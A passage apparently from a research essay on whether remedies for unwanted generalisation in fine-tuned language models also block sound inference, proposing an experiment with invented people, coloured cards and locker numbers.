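None of these experiments shows whether a remedy preserves sound inference. Kaplan and colleagues chose largely unrelated facts, such as the capital of one state and the language of one book, so a remedy had hardly any useful transfer to remove. The overlap that pushes Milan towards Greece may also let a model that has learned the emblems of other European places give Munich the right one. In their experiments, self-distillation roughly halved how far the model's representations of untrained entities moved. That helps if the movement is interference, but some of it could be the start of a correct inference.

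A test would have to measure both at once. It could reuse the coloured cards, with equal numbers of people in Tokyo and Paris. Each person would also get a random locker number, which the training text would state for most people but not for Mara Venn, and "not stated" would be an acceptable answer. The experimenter would train one model normally and another with each remedy, then compare the models at the same level of recall.

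| Question | Well-founded answer | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Mara Venn's card | green, with high confidence | uncertainty: the remedy has blocked sound inference |
| Emperor Naruhito's card | green, with high confidence | uncertainty: old and new facts no longer combine |
| Mara Venn's locker | not stated | a confident number |
| Lena Ostrow's card | not stated, or equal odds | a confident colour |
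| The colour of sand | the same as before training | green or red |

Measuring accuracy would not be enough for Lena Ostrow and people like her, because accuracy does not reflect the model's confidence. If half of them have green cards, a model that gives each colour 50% has an average loss of 0.69, while one that gives 99% to a single colour has a loss of 2.31, although both are right half the time. A successful remedy would improve the answers about lockers and strangers without lowering the model's confidence in Mara Venn's card. Merely making the model more cautious would improve those answers but also lower that confidence.

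Accidental patterns are a harder case. If every Tokyo resident in the training text happened to own a dog, the data would support "Mara Venn owns a dog" as strongly as "Mara Venn's card is green", and models readily learn arbitrary pairings. The experimenter could therefore add two sentences to the training text, stating that each city issues its own cards and that dog ownership is unrelated to where people live. A model that infers soundly should then conclude that Mara Venn's card is green but stay uncertain about the dog. If it were equally confident of both, it would be following the patterns without taking their causes into account.
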